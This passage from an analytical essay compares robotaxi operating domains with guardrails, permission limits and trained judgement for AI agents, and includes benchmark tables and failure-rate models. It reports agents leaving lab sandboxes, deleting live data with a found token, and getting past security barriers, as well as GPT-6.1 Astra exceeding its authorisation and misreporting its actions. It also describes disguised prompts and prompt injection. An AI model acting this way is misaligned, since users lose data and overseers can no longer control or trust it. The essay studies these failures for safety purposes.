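- the context, such as the time of day and who is present
- rules about authorisation
- social norms such as privacy

The first three follow established practice for operating domains. Bensalem and colleagues added the last two because language-model agents work inside institutions.

A coding agent has few physical surroundings to measure. Whether it may change a file depends mostly on who owns the file, what that person agreed to, and who else relies on it. These are matters of authorisation and social norms, the newest parts of the domain, so the domain would have to be defined mostly in those terms. No instrument can detect whether a colleague still needs a folder in the way that a light meter can detect that a corridor is too dark.

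### Why an agent may not detect that it has left its domain

An agent's model receives information about its surroundings mostly as text. Software can flag text that looks unlike the training data, but Bensalem and colleagues note that unusual inputs do not establish whether a system has left its domain. An agent may have to read an error log full of strange symbols as part of its job, and a settings file that looks ordinary may point to a live database outside its domain.

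Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to settle the question. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model asked to rewrite a passage. A guard may be unable to distinguish a user improving a text written in a second language from one disguising plagiarism, because the request and the passage could be identical in both cases.

A clearly written domain does not solve this problem. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) turned language models into 21 assistants with narrow purposes, such as booking medical appointments, and instructed each on what to handle and what to refuse. They then asked each assistant legitimate questions and thousands of unrelated ones, mostly exam questions. They also had another model rewrite the unrelated questions to look like part of the assistant's job. For example, a question about writing "8 and 2 over 4" as an improper fraction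 became a request to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit.

The table shows results in English for some of the 20 freely available models in the test.

| Model | Accepted legitimate requests | Refused plain unrelated requests | Refused disguised unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
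| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% | 81.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3 30B with reasoning | 82.1% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 96.3% | 96.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning | 93.3% | 37.9% | 3.9% |

On average, the first three models failed to refuse 12% of the plain unrelated requests and 83% of the disguised ones. Mistral refused many more of the disguised requests but also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Reasoning before answering made one Qwen model far better at spotting disguised requests but made another of nearly the same size worse. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the models' sizes or from the fact that they reason.

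Answering a question about fractions does no harm, and a human receptionist might do it too. Lei and colleagues treat such answers as a warning sign, since a model that can't recognise an obviously unrelated request may not follow more complicated limits either. That is plausible, but their results do not measure how often an agent would take a harmful action outside its domain. Reminding the models of their instructions improved refusals of unrelated requests by up to 41% for Llama-3.3 70B. But these assistants had a written purpose to compare requests against, which a general-purpose agent lacks.

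The disguised requests also show that people can write a web page or an email to mislead an agent, a problem that weather does not create. Bensalem and colleagues list prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, among the weaknesses that become more serious once a model can act. The evidence an agent uses to confirm that it is inside its domain may therefore come from the person trying to make it act outside that domain.

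An agent can also gain new abilities during a task, whereas a robotaxi has the same brakes and steering throughout a trip. *AgentDistill* (2025) describes Alita, a general-purpose agent that can generate its own connections to new tools. An agent with a command line can install programs, and the PocketOS agent gained the power to delete live data by finding a token in an unrelated file. An operating domain that lists an agent's tools may therefore become inaccurate during the task.

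More capable agents may also find unexpected ways out of their intended boundaries. NVIDIA notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all reported agents operating outside such boundaries in the summer of 2026. Some agents got from a laboratory environment to the open internet or gained access to other companies' systems. These cases show that a boundary can fail even when skilled people have deliberately built an environment to enforce it. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the reports do not show how often this happens in ordinary products.

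Cars have a much milder version of the same problem. Koopman and Widen argue that driving on public roads already strains safety methods in which engineers identify hazards and deal with each one before release. If there are very many hazards and each is extremely rare, a good deal of risk may remain after engineers have dealt with every hazard they found. In one incident, many robotaxis became stranded on a San Francisco street, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the area had overloaded the mobile phone network. A list of roads, speeds and weather conditions would not include network capacity.

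### Who would declare the domain

A robotaxi company usually develops the driving software, runs the fleet and applies for the permit, so it is clearly the one that should declare the operating domain. Even in the car industry, it is less clear who should do this when several companies share the work. Heyn and colleagues studied an automotive supplier that had difficulty defining the operating context for its machine-learning systems. They found major uncertainty about how to define and document that context across a diverse and distributed industry.

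An agent's model, harness and task may come from three different parties, each with only part of the knowledge needed to declare an operating domain. For example, a firm that deploys the agent knows its own business and can choose the tools, but may know little about the model's weaknesses.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers provide general assurance for a model, independent of any application, and that an engineering process then adjust and constrain the model's behaviour once the application is known. This makes the deploying firm the natural party to declare the operating domain. To do so, the firm needs to know what the developer tested, such as which languages, tools and errors. The arrangement works poorly when an individual subscribes to a general-purpose agent directly, because there is no deploying firm between the developer and the user.

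The EU's AI Act gives the initial task to the provider, the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider states this purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Firms that use high-risk systems have to follow the instructions. If a firm changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the firm takes on the provider's obligations.

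This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, because it discourages a firm from buying a writing assistant and using it to screen job applicants without further checks. But the Act also recognises general-purpose AI systems. A provider could describe its agent's purpose as "everyday work on a computer", which excludes almost no use of a computer.

Someone or something must also enforce a declared operating domain. Koopman and Widen describe an investigation into a driving automation system whose cars hit emergency vehicles in at least 14 crashes, with 15 injuries and one death. They connect the eventual recall to the system's failure to enforce its operating domain and to do enough to keep human drivers attentive. Terms of use that warn against connecting an agent to live data would likewise leave enforcement to the user, who may not realise that the data are live.

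### Failures inside a declared domain

Even a well-enforced domain would not have prevented the Cruise dragging, since nothing in the public record puts the car outside its domain that night. Koopman and Widen describe another robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The truck was crossing on red with its lights and siren on. Junctions, green lights and fire trucks are ordinary parts of city driving, so the company could have excluded the situation from the domain only by keeping its cars out of the city.

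Using assumptions about the operating domain can make a mistake more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a car on a freeway could reject a reported bicycle because bicycles are not allowed there. This is useful if the bicycle is a picture on the back of a truck, but wrong if someone has ridden onto the freeway by mistake.

In Khlaaf's method, assessors use the operating domain to find hazards, then write safety requirements to deal with them, because defining the domain is not enough. In one of her examples, a car has to move into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement adds that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Assessors could not derive that limit from a list of permitted roads and weather.

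The same is true of ordinary software errors. Any realistic domain for a coding agent has to include missing files, because they are common in software projects. In the Cornell experiment, agents often behaved unsafely when a file they needed was missing. The agents' developers could have included projects with missing files in the domain without deciding whether an agent may search the rest of the computer for a missing file.

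## Permission limits and trained judgement as substitutes for a domain description

A permission limit is a rule that software outside the model enforces on an agent's actions. If the harness lets an agent read only one project folder, the agent can't search the rest of the computer for a missing file, whether somebody deleted the file, misspelled its name or never created it. The developer can set this limit without knowing why the file is missing. Developers also train models to respond sensibly to situations that nobody listed. Neither method requires a description of the conditions in which the agent will work.

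### Conditions on surroundings and conditions on actions

"Dry roads only" restricts the surroundings in which a car may drive, while "no deletion outside this folder" restricts what an agent may do. If the car's sensors miss water on the road, it drives on despite the restriction. Software can enforce the folder limit by checking what the agent is about to delete, without any information about what has gone wrong or what the user wanted.

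A rule that limits actions still works when the system has misjudged its situation. For example, a rule to stay put after every collision would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian. When an agent obeys the folder rule, its user usually loses only some time.

Hong and colleagues describe how a program can apply a rule before a tool call runs. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket.

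1. The model produces a tool call that names the ticket and the customer.
2. Before running it, ordinary code looks up the ticket in the airline's records and compares its owner with that customer.
3. If they match, the harness cancels the ticket.
4. If they differ, the harness cancels nothing and returns an error that explains which rule the call broke. The model's next output can take that error into account.

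Hong and colleagues call such a check a symbolic guardrail, because a program applies an explicit rule. In a neural guardrail, a second language model evaluates the action. The model can account for factors that no simple rule captures, but it can be wrong, so it makes bad actions less likely without ruling them out.

The study considers six kinds of symbolic guardrail:

- **API validation** compares the details of a call with known facts, as in the ticket example.
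- **Schema constraints** reject any output that does not have a permitted form.
- **Temporal logic** controls the order of calls, for example by blocking every other tool until the customer has logged in.
- **Information flow control** keeps data from reaching the wrong place, such as other passengers' details reaching the agent.
- **User confirmation** has a program, and not the model, ask the user to approve an action.
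- **Response templates** replace the model's wording with fixed text, such as a standard summary after a cancellation.

### How much of a policy a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues needed agents with written, checkable policies to find out how many real rules these six methods can enforce. They took two policies from existing benchmarks, for an airline's customer service agent and a car's voice assistant. Their third agent, which handles medical records, had no such policy, so they generated 88 requirements, partly by asking a language model for rules and partly through an automated hazard analysis. They set aside sentences that placed no requirement on the agent's behaviour and, for each remaining sentence, judged whether at least one of the six methods could enforce it.

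They also ran the agents with and without the guardrails. The table gives their results with GPT-5. A violation here means breaking at least one rule that a program could have enforced.

| | Airline service | In-car assistant | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements on the agent | 51 | 18 | 57 |
| Enforceable by a program | 42 (82%) | 17 (94%) | 34 (60%) |
| Tasks in the experiment | 50 | 100 | 300 |
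| Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| Tasks completed, no guardrails | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Tasks completed, with guardrails | 70% | 72% | 67% |

Across the three policies, a program could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Nearly all of these needed only a simple check, but five, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or information flow control, which take more work to build.

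Violations necessarily fell to zero with the guardrails on, because the researchers counted only violations that the guardrails block. The results without guardrails are more informative. The model broke an enforceable rule in about a fifth of the tasks, even though its instructions contained the whole policy. The older GPT-4o did so in 52% of the airline tasks. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of tasks.

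Task success rose with guardrails in every comparison, although the gains for the airline agent were small enough to be chance. The medical agent's gain depends on which tools it had when it ran without guardrails. With the original benchmark's two generic tools instead of eight specific ones, it completed 64% of its tasks, and the rise from there to 67% with guardrails could also be chance. Based on the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps, because an agent that learns which rule it has broken can try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result.

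The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the facts that the check uses. For six of the airline agent's 16 tools, the guardrail needs an extra detail, such as the customer's identity, which the model supplies. If someone has misled the model about who the customer is, the check may pass when it should fail. An airline could avoid this by taking the identity from the customer's login.

### Limits for an agent without a fixed job

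The airline could write its rules because it knows what the agent is for. For a general-purpose agent, someone could write rules for each task, such as requiring the agent to ask before clicking "Create group" on one website. But few users would write precise rules before every request, and if a model writes them instead, its mistakes end up in the rules. Hong and colleagues conclude that companies for which a single incident could be very costly should prefer domain-specific agents.

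That conclusion is too pessimistic about permission limits. A user can confine an agent to a folder, cap its spending at $20, block it from the internet or give it read-only access to a database. None of these rules depends on the task. The user only has to know what they can't accept losing, which is easier than predicting what the agent will encounter.

Such a limit holds only if every route to the action passes through the check, which security engineers call complete mediation. An agent with a command line can destroy a file by deleting it, by saving an empty file over it or by writing a short program that does either. A check that searches commands for the word "delete" would miss the last two. The operating system can enforce the rule better because it handles every change to a file, however the agent requested it. For a cloud database, the provider has to enforce the limit. PocketOS's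 provider offered tokens with narrower permissions, but the token the agent found could delete live data.

### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. A customer demands $90, and the agent issues two refunds of $45, each within the limit. Or suppose an agent may read customer records and send email. Each permission is reasonable for an office assistant, but together they allow it to email the records to a stranger.

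A developer who thinks of these cases can cap the daily total or control where customer data may go, but thinking of them all is harder. An agent with 20 tools can make 400 different ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 sequences of three, not counting the different details each call might contain. The developer again faces a list too long to write, this time of actions rather than situations.

Pan and colleagues recommend adding a monitor that compares the whole sequence of actions with the authorised task. If an agent asked to tidy a calendar opened customer records, the monitor might flag that the task didn't require them. They acknowledge that it is still difficult to work out from a record of the agent's actions what went wrong and where. The monitor also has to assess what a task requires, so it lacks some of the certainty that made a simple check attractive.

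The problem grows when agents delegate work to other agents. Each agent may summarise the permissions when it hands over work, and the summary can omit a restriction. Pan and colleagues cite experiments on some centrally organised groups of agents in which violations of authorisation became more common as delegation chains grew longer, even where the agents completed more tasks. They therefore want software to check every consequential action against the original authorisation rather than an intermediate agent's account of it.

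### Rules that need context, and rights that agents need

Hong and colleagues found that their guardrails could not enforce requirements about the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. Under the airline's policy, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. If a passenger writes, "You've lost my bag three times, so what are you going to do about it?", people could disagree about whether that is an explicit request.

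A program could enforce a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That rule is predictable, but it would turn away the passenger with the lost bag. Hong and colleagues treat the choice as an engineering trade-off between the drawbacks of a stricter design and the risk that remains without one.

Even test designers have trouble being consistent. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer looks promising, but it is supposed to answer a nearly identical question elsewhere. No rule could satisfy both requirements.

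Bloomfield and Rushby go further and conclude that a guard cannot reliably apply general principles to a general-purpose system, because the guard would need an accurate picture of the world to interpret those principles. Their argument is convincing for a principle such as "avoid harm", but it does not apply to the folder rule, which a program can check by reading a file's location.

Narrow limits can also make an agent less useful. The airline's guardrails blocked only actions that the airline never wanted, so they barely reduced usefulness. But a general-purpose agent may need a restricted permission for its next task. In the earlier example of the shop owner whose website no longer shows prices, an agent with read-only access can discover that the website can't reach its database, but it can't repair the connection. Permission to change settings would allow most repairs, but it would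 also let the agent take the whole site offline. Permission to restore backups would allow a few more repairs, but it would put this month's orders at risk.

### The case for trained judgement

An agent still has to choose what to do within its permissions, and here a language model has an advantage over the Cruise car. Cruise's software could only choose among the responses its engineers had defined, even though there were several signs that something was badly wrong. A language model can respond to a combination of facts that nobody wrote a category for.

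Bloomfield and Rushby recount a test that the philosopher Seth Lazar gave to ChatGPT. He told it to imagine being an assistance robot outside a supermarket, where a woman carrying several shopping bags is reaching for a small child's hand as they approach the car park. ChatGPT explained why the robot should offer to carry some of the bags and not take the child's hand. Probably no developer had written a rule for this scene.

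Bloomfield and Rushby find the answer remarkable but doubt that such demonstrations show a system is trustworthy. The test also skipped the step where Cruise's software failed, because Lazar described the situation accurately in words. If he had described a side impact when the pedestrian was under the front of the car, sound reasoning could still have led to the wrong action. Software agents have a somewhat easier task than cars because error logs and settings are already text, but that text may omit the decisive fact, such as which environment a storage volume belongs to.

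Anthropic has made the fullest public commitment to judgement. In January 2026 it released a new version of the "constitution" it uses to train its model Claude. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes how the document formalises the company's training of Claude to reason about values in unanticipated situations. According to Anthropic, good judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations in ways that fixed rules cannot, but "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". The company generally prefers to cultivate judgement and tries to explain the rules it does impose.

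Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, classifies the constitution as mostly broad standards, with few clear-cut rules, and argues that this choice has implications well beyond drafting style. One practical implication is that an outsider can check whether an agent deleted something outside a folder, but people may disagree about whether it showed good judgement.

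Anthropic accepts that clear rules are better in some circumstances. It lists three:

- Errors would be so costly that predictability becomes critical.
- There is reason to think that individual judgement isn't robust enough.
- The lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

Deleting a company's live database meets the first condition, and an agent that reads web pages written by strangers often meets the third. Much of what general-purpose agents do therefore calls for rules under Anthropic's own criteria.

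The constitution contains some absolute rules, which Anthropic calls "hard constraints" and reserves for especially high-stakes behaviours. But whether the model follows these rules still depends on its training. Bloomfield and Rushby, discussing an earlier edition, compare this way of training to a fox guarding the henhouse, because a second AI system judges whether the model's answers follow the constitution. They concede that the technique seems rather effective, but for assurance they would still want an independent guard outside the model to enforce the rules.

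### Cummings's comparison with driving software

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that neither self-driving cars nor language models have this kind of judgement. She wrote that both rely on the same statistical principles, cars to guess the next steering input and language models to guess the next word, and that neither can "understand" a situation, its context, or the unobserved factors a person would consider.

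In one of Cummings's examples, a Cruise robotaxi was turning left at a junction in June 2022. Its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked in the middle of the junction and the other car hit it, injuring people in both cars. Cummings blamed a lack of judgement under uncertainty and expected language models to fail in the same way.

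Parts of her comparison are out of date. She wrote that a language model may produce nonsense, whereas a car can kill. That was a fair contrast for a chatbot, but an agent can output a command that wipes a database. She also thought that a language model could not learn about a new phenomenon until it appeared often enough in the training data. An agent can now find a page published that morning and use it in the same task, because the harness adds the page to the model's input. The model doesn't change, so the knowledge is lost after the task unless the harness saves it.

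Researchers still disagree about whether language models "understand" anything. Bloomfield and Rushby write that these models lack an explicit model of the world but may develop an implicit one in training, and they cite research on both sides. Cummings's claims are narrower and easier to test. She wrote that reordering the words in a request changes the reply, and that models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough.

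### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured both of these things in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They circulated a first version in February 2026 and later added models from as recently as May. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest.

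Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divided reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. Each agent attempted each task five times.
- **Robustness** is how much of its success survives technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
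- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks set constraints, and how severe the violations are.

Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The formula for consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40. Its accuracy is 60% and its consistency is 1, the maximum. A second agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its accuracy is the same, but its consistency is about 0.04. A firm could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

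The team tested robustness to faults with software that intercepted the agents' calls to tools and services and triggered a fault in 20% of them. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate-limit errors 20%, and network failures 15%. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. Most models did almost as well with the faults as without them.

This result is weaker than it looks. In the published pseudocode, the testing software automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten would then reach the agent, affecting roughly 2% of all calls. An agent making 20 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of encountering any fault. The measure also records only whether the agent still completed its task, so the agents in the Cornell experiment might have scored well on it while getting around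 security barriers.

The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over about two years of new models while reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem, which makes their behaviour more variable.

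The overall score may understate progress because two of its measures, robustness to faults and to changed formats, had little room to rise. They make up two-ninths of the score and were already close to their maximum for most models. Agents also lose points for reaching the same correct answer by different routes, which could be a sign of flexibility. But neither of these scoring choices affects the finding that outcomes were inconsistent. This inconsistency is a serious problem for anyone relying on an agent's judgement, since an agent that recognises a dangerous deletion on four attempts out of five will still carry it out on the fifth.

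Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke far fewer constraints on the airline tasks. Severe violations were rare, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. The team used GPT-4o to identify violations, so these counts contain some error.

Cummings's point about wording still partly holds. Most leading models handled rephrased requests well on the airline tasks, but several did noticeably worse with them on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the airline's small set of tools, which limits how much a misreading can change what the agent does. An agent searching the open web may run an entirely different search because it read the request slightly differently. This is evidence that restricting an agent's actions can make its judgement more reliable as well as less dangerous.

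Her claim that models cannot assess their own estimates is now too strong. Recent models, especially Claude, state an average confidence much closer to their actual success rate. Recognising which answers are wrong is harder. A model that succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100 and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which 30 to check. On GAIA, models had not noticeably improved at recognising their wrong answers. On the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores even modestly useful for setting aside likely failures. The researchers also asked for each score after the agent had finished, when a harmful action would already have taken place.

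### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI encountered a related problem with a more capable model. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

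Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra could continue a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that Astra sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and showed more deceptive behaviour than the earlier model in internal tests.

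At the same time, Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The two goals conflict because a locked file and a confusing error message can both look like obstacles, and a model that has learned to persist may try to get past either.

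None of these reports includes a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how far Astra fell short or how it would have behaved in ordinary products. The decision still shows that a more capable model can be worse at respecting limits, and that OpenAI considered the shortfall serious enough to cancel a release. It also weakens the hope that judgement will become dependable simply as models improve. Astra's inaccurate reports about its work are a separate concern, because people who review an agent's work afterwards often start from the agent's own summary.

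### Combining limits with judgement

Pan and colleagues propose that firms describe an agent's work as carefully as they would for a junior operator, but restrict its access as they would for an untrusted service account (a login that a program uses). The instructions tell the agent which tools to use, what to verify and when to ask for help. Separate software that the agent cannot switch off enforces the important restrictions. When this software detects a risk, it keeps a more detailed log, pauses the agent, refers the matter to a person or cuts the agent off completely, depending on the severity.

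In the shop owner's case, the agent could read the whole website project and change its connection settings. The harness would keep the old settings so that the owner could go back to them. Restoring a backup over the live orders would need her approval. The model would then use its judgement to find the fault, which no rule could do. If it wrongly concluded that the orders were corrupt, the worst it could do by itself would be to put a wrong address in the settings.

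This arrangement also eases the conflict that Jain described. Persistence is less dangerous when the agent can't get past the boundary, so a developer can allow more persistence inside it. But the boundary has to be sound, because a persistent agent is more likely to find its weak points. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI paused work involving tool use with its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions.

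The failure rates of the two protections can be multiplied together only if the limits are no more likely to fail when the model's judgement has failed. On that assumption, if a model attempts a ruinous action in one task out of 1,000 and the permission limits stop 99 of every 100 attempts, one task in 100,000 ends in ruin. A second language model acting as a guardrail is especially unlikely to meet this assumption, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents running on the same model tend to fail together. A simple program is more independent of the model, but the person who wrote its rules may have held the same false belief that the model acted on.

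Bloomfield and Rushby worry that developers will remove external checks as models improve. They expect minor failures to become less frequent but see little reason to expect a large decline in serious ones. The Princeton results on safety are somewhat more encouraging than this prediction. Still, a firm that removes a check because its agent has behaved well for six months has learned very little about an error that occurs once in several years.

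Permission limits and trained judgement together do not replace everything an operating domain provides. A buyer who knows that an agent can't delete files outside one folder still doesn't know how well it prepares tax returns. Some harmful actions can also pass both protections. For example, a colleague might store the only copy of the customer database in a folder named "test-data", and a user might then ask the agent to clear that folder. The agent has permission to do so, and nothing in the request or the folder's name suggests that clearing it would do harm.

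## Whether fixing failures after incidents scales to agents

If an agent clears a folder named "test-data" and destroys the only copy of a customer database, the developer can find out what happened and change something to prevent a repeat. Robotaxi companies improve their cars partly this way. How safe this makes a system depends mostly on how many ways it can fail and how rare each one is.

### A model of repeated fixing

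A failure type is a class of situations that produce the same failure and that one fix would remove. In a simple model, failure type *i* occurs at a steady rate *r*ᵢ, independently of the others, and engineers remove it for good the first time it occurs. After an exposure *T*, which could be miles driven or tasks run, the chance that type *i* has not yet occurred is exp(−*r*ᵢ*T*). Until it occurs, it keeps contributing *r*ᵢ to the failure rate. The expected failure rate after exposure *T* is therefore the sum over all types:

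Σ *r*ᵢ · exp(−*r*ᵢ*T*)

The table compares two imaginary systems that both start with 10 failures per million miles.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failure types | 10 | 10,000 |
| Rate of each type | 1 per million miles | 1 per billion miles |
| Expected fixes in the first million miles | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Failures per million miles after 1 million miles | 3.7 | 9.99 |
| After 10 million miles | 0.0005 | 9.9 |
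| After 1 billion miles | Practically 0 | 3.7 |

Systems A and B had the same failure rate on the first day. After a million miles, B's engineers have fixed more failures than A's, but B is almost as dangerous as it was at the start. The number of failures a company has fixed is therefore a poor measure of its progress.

### An upper limit on the remaining failures

Engineers rarely know the rate of each failure type. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* shows that engineers can still put an upper limit on the remaining failure rate if they know the number of types.

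A single type with rate *r* contributes *r*·exp(−*rT*) to the expected failure rate. If *r* is high, the type has probably occurred already and engineers have removed it. If *r* is very low, the type is probably still there but contributes little. The contribution is largest at *r* = 1/*T*, where its derivative with respect to *r*, exp(−*rT*)·(1 − *rT*), is zero. This maximum is 1/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718, so *N* types together contribute at most *N*/(*eT*).

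After a million miles, system A is exactly at this limit because each of its types has a rate of 1/*T*. For system B, the limit at that point is about 3,700 failures per million miles, which is useless because the system started with only 10. The limit doesn't fall below 10 until the cars have driven about 370 million miles.

Bishop (2002) derived the same limit for separate tests instead of hours of operation, which suits agents because they work in tasks. An agent with 1,000 failure types that has run a million tasks would fail at most about once every 2,700 tasks. To guarantee at most one failure per million tasks, it would need to have run about 370 million tasks.

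The limit is pessimistic, but usually not extremely so. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that it is about four times the actual failure rate if the rates of the types are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. They also compared it with data from a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults. Most of the times between failures were at least as long as the theory predicted. One failure came far sooner, and an earlier correction had caused it.

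This reasoning depends on *N*, the number of faults. For an ordinary program, engineers can estimate *N* from the amount of code. No comparable estimate exists for a general-purpose agent, whose failure types also depend on what its users ask for. If *N* has no limit, neither does *N*/(*eT*), and no amount of exposure gives any assurance. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and correction do not change the failure rate.

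### When use creates new failure types

The model so far assumes that all failure types exist from the start. Suppose instead that new types appear at a rate of *a* per million tasks because users bring new kinds of work or connect new tools. Each type still causes one failure before engineers remove it.

If there are *n* types at a given moment, each with rate *r*, the system fails *rn* times per million tasks, and engineers remove *rn* types. The number of types stops changing when removals equal arrivals, which happens when *rn* = *a*. In the long run, the failure rate therefore equals the rate at which new types arrive. The rarity of each type affects only how long the failure rate takes to reach this level.

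Imperfect repairs raise the long-run failure rate. If engineers need *d* failures of a given type to diagnose and fix it, the rate is *da*. If each fix also has a probability *p* of creating a new type, the rate becomes *da*/(1 − *p*). With two new types per million tasks, three failures before each successful fix and a 20% chance that a fix creates another type, the system would settle at 7.5 failures per million tasks.

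Bishop and Bloomfield also considered faulty corrections and upgrades, and concluded that their original limit would still roughly hold in the long run. A fault introduced late has had less time to cause a failure, but this matters less as exposure grows. Their argument works for occasional changes, but if new types of fault keep appearing, some will always be recent and the effect will not fade.

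### What the Cruise collision could show

Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and running simulations before it estimated that its failure could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

To work out how surprising the October 2023 collision was, we also need to know how far the cars had driven. Three weeks after the collision, *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (Koopman, 2023) put the total at about 5 million miles per company in San Francisco. This is not Cruise's own count of driverless miles, so the result is approximate. If the failure occurs on average once per 10 million miles, the chance of seeing it at least once within 5 million miles is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. If it occurs once per 100 million miles, the chance is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 5%.

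If Cruise's estimate is right, the collision was therefore somewhere between mildly and very unlucky. One collision in 5 million miles isn't enough to pin down the true rate, which could be from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million (a 95% confidence interval).

Nobody had singled out this failure beforehand, which also affects what the collision can show. Suppose the cars had 20 equally serious failure types, each with a rate of one per 100 million miles. Each type would have had a 5% chance of appearing by then, but the chance of at least one appearing would have been 63%. Fixing the one that appeared would still have left 19. Cruise could have observed the same collision if there had only ever been one type, in which case the same fix would have solved the whole problem.

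A single event is more useful as evidence about the design. Koopman's proposed rule that a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby would cover many collisions that have never happened. In the model, adding such a rule after one failure removes several terms from the sum.

Checking a repair by driving takes much longer. If a failure occurs once per 10 million miles, an unrepaired fleet has about a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without one. To meet a 5% threshold, a repaired fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without a recurrence. For a failure that occurs once per 100 million miles, the distance is about 300 million miles.

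### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its number of crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
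| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |

This works out to about three of the most serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has also passed the 100 million miles that Koopman's 2023 slides gave as the minimum for proving safety.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and identifies them so that others can check the counts. It adjusts the human figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to the police, so the 82% figure partly depends on that estimate. It doesn't adjust for underreporting of serious crashes. Waymo acknowledges that no comparison between human and automated driving is perfect.

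The human benchmark excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the data as limited because the cars drive only on mapped urban roads. Koopman, replying to a reader of his newsletter, called Waymo's claims overstated and said it would be years before anyone knows how robotaxis affect safety overall.

Even with these reservations, the record is good evidence that repeated fixing can accompany good results in a bounded domain. It doesn't show how much the fixes contributed, because Waymo's cars may have been careful from the start and the company has made many changes besides fixing individual faults. But the record would be surprising if Waymo's cars resembled system B, whose failures are individually too rare to find but add up to a high total rate.

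### A fix that took several attempts

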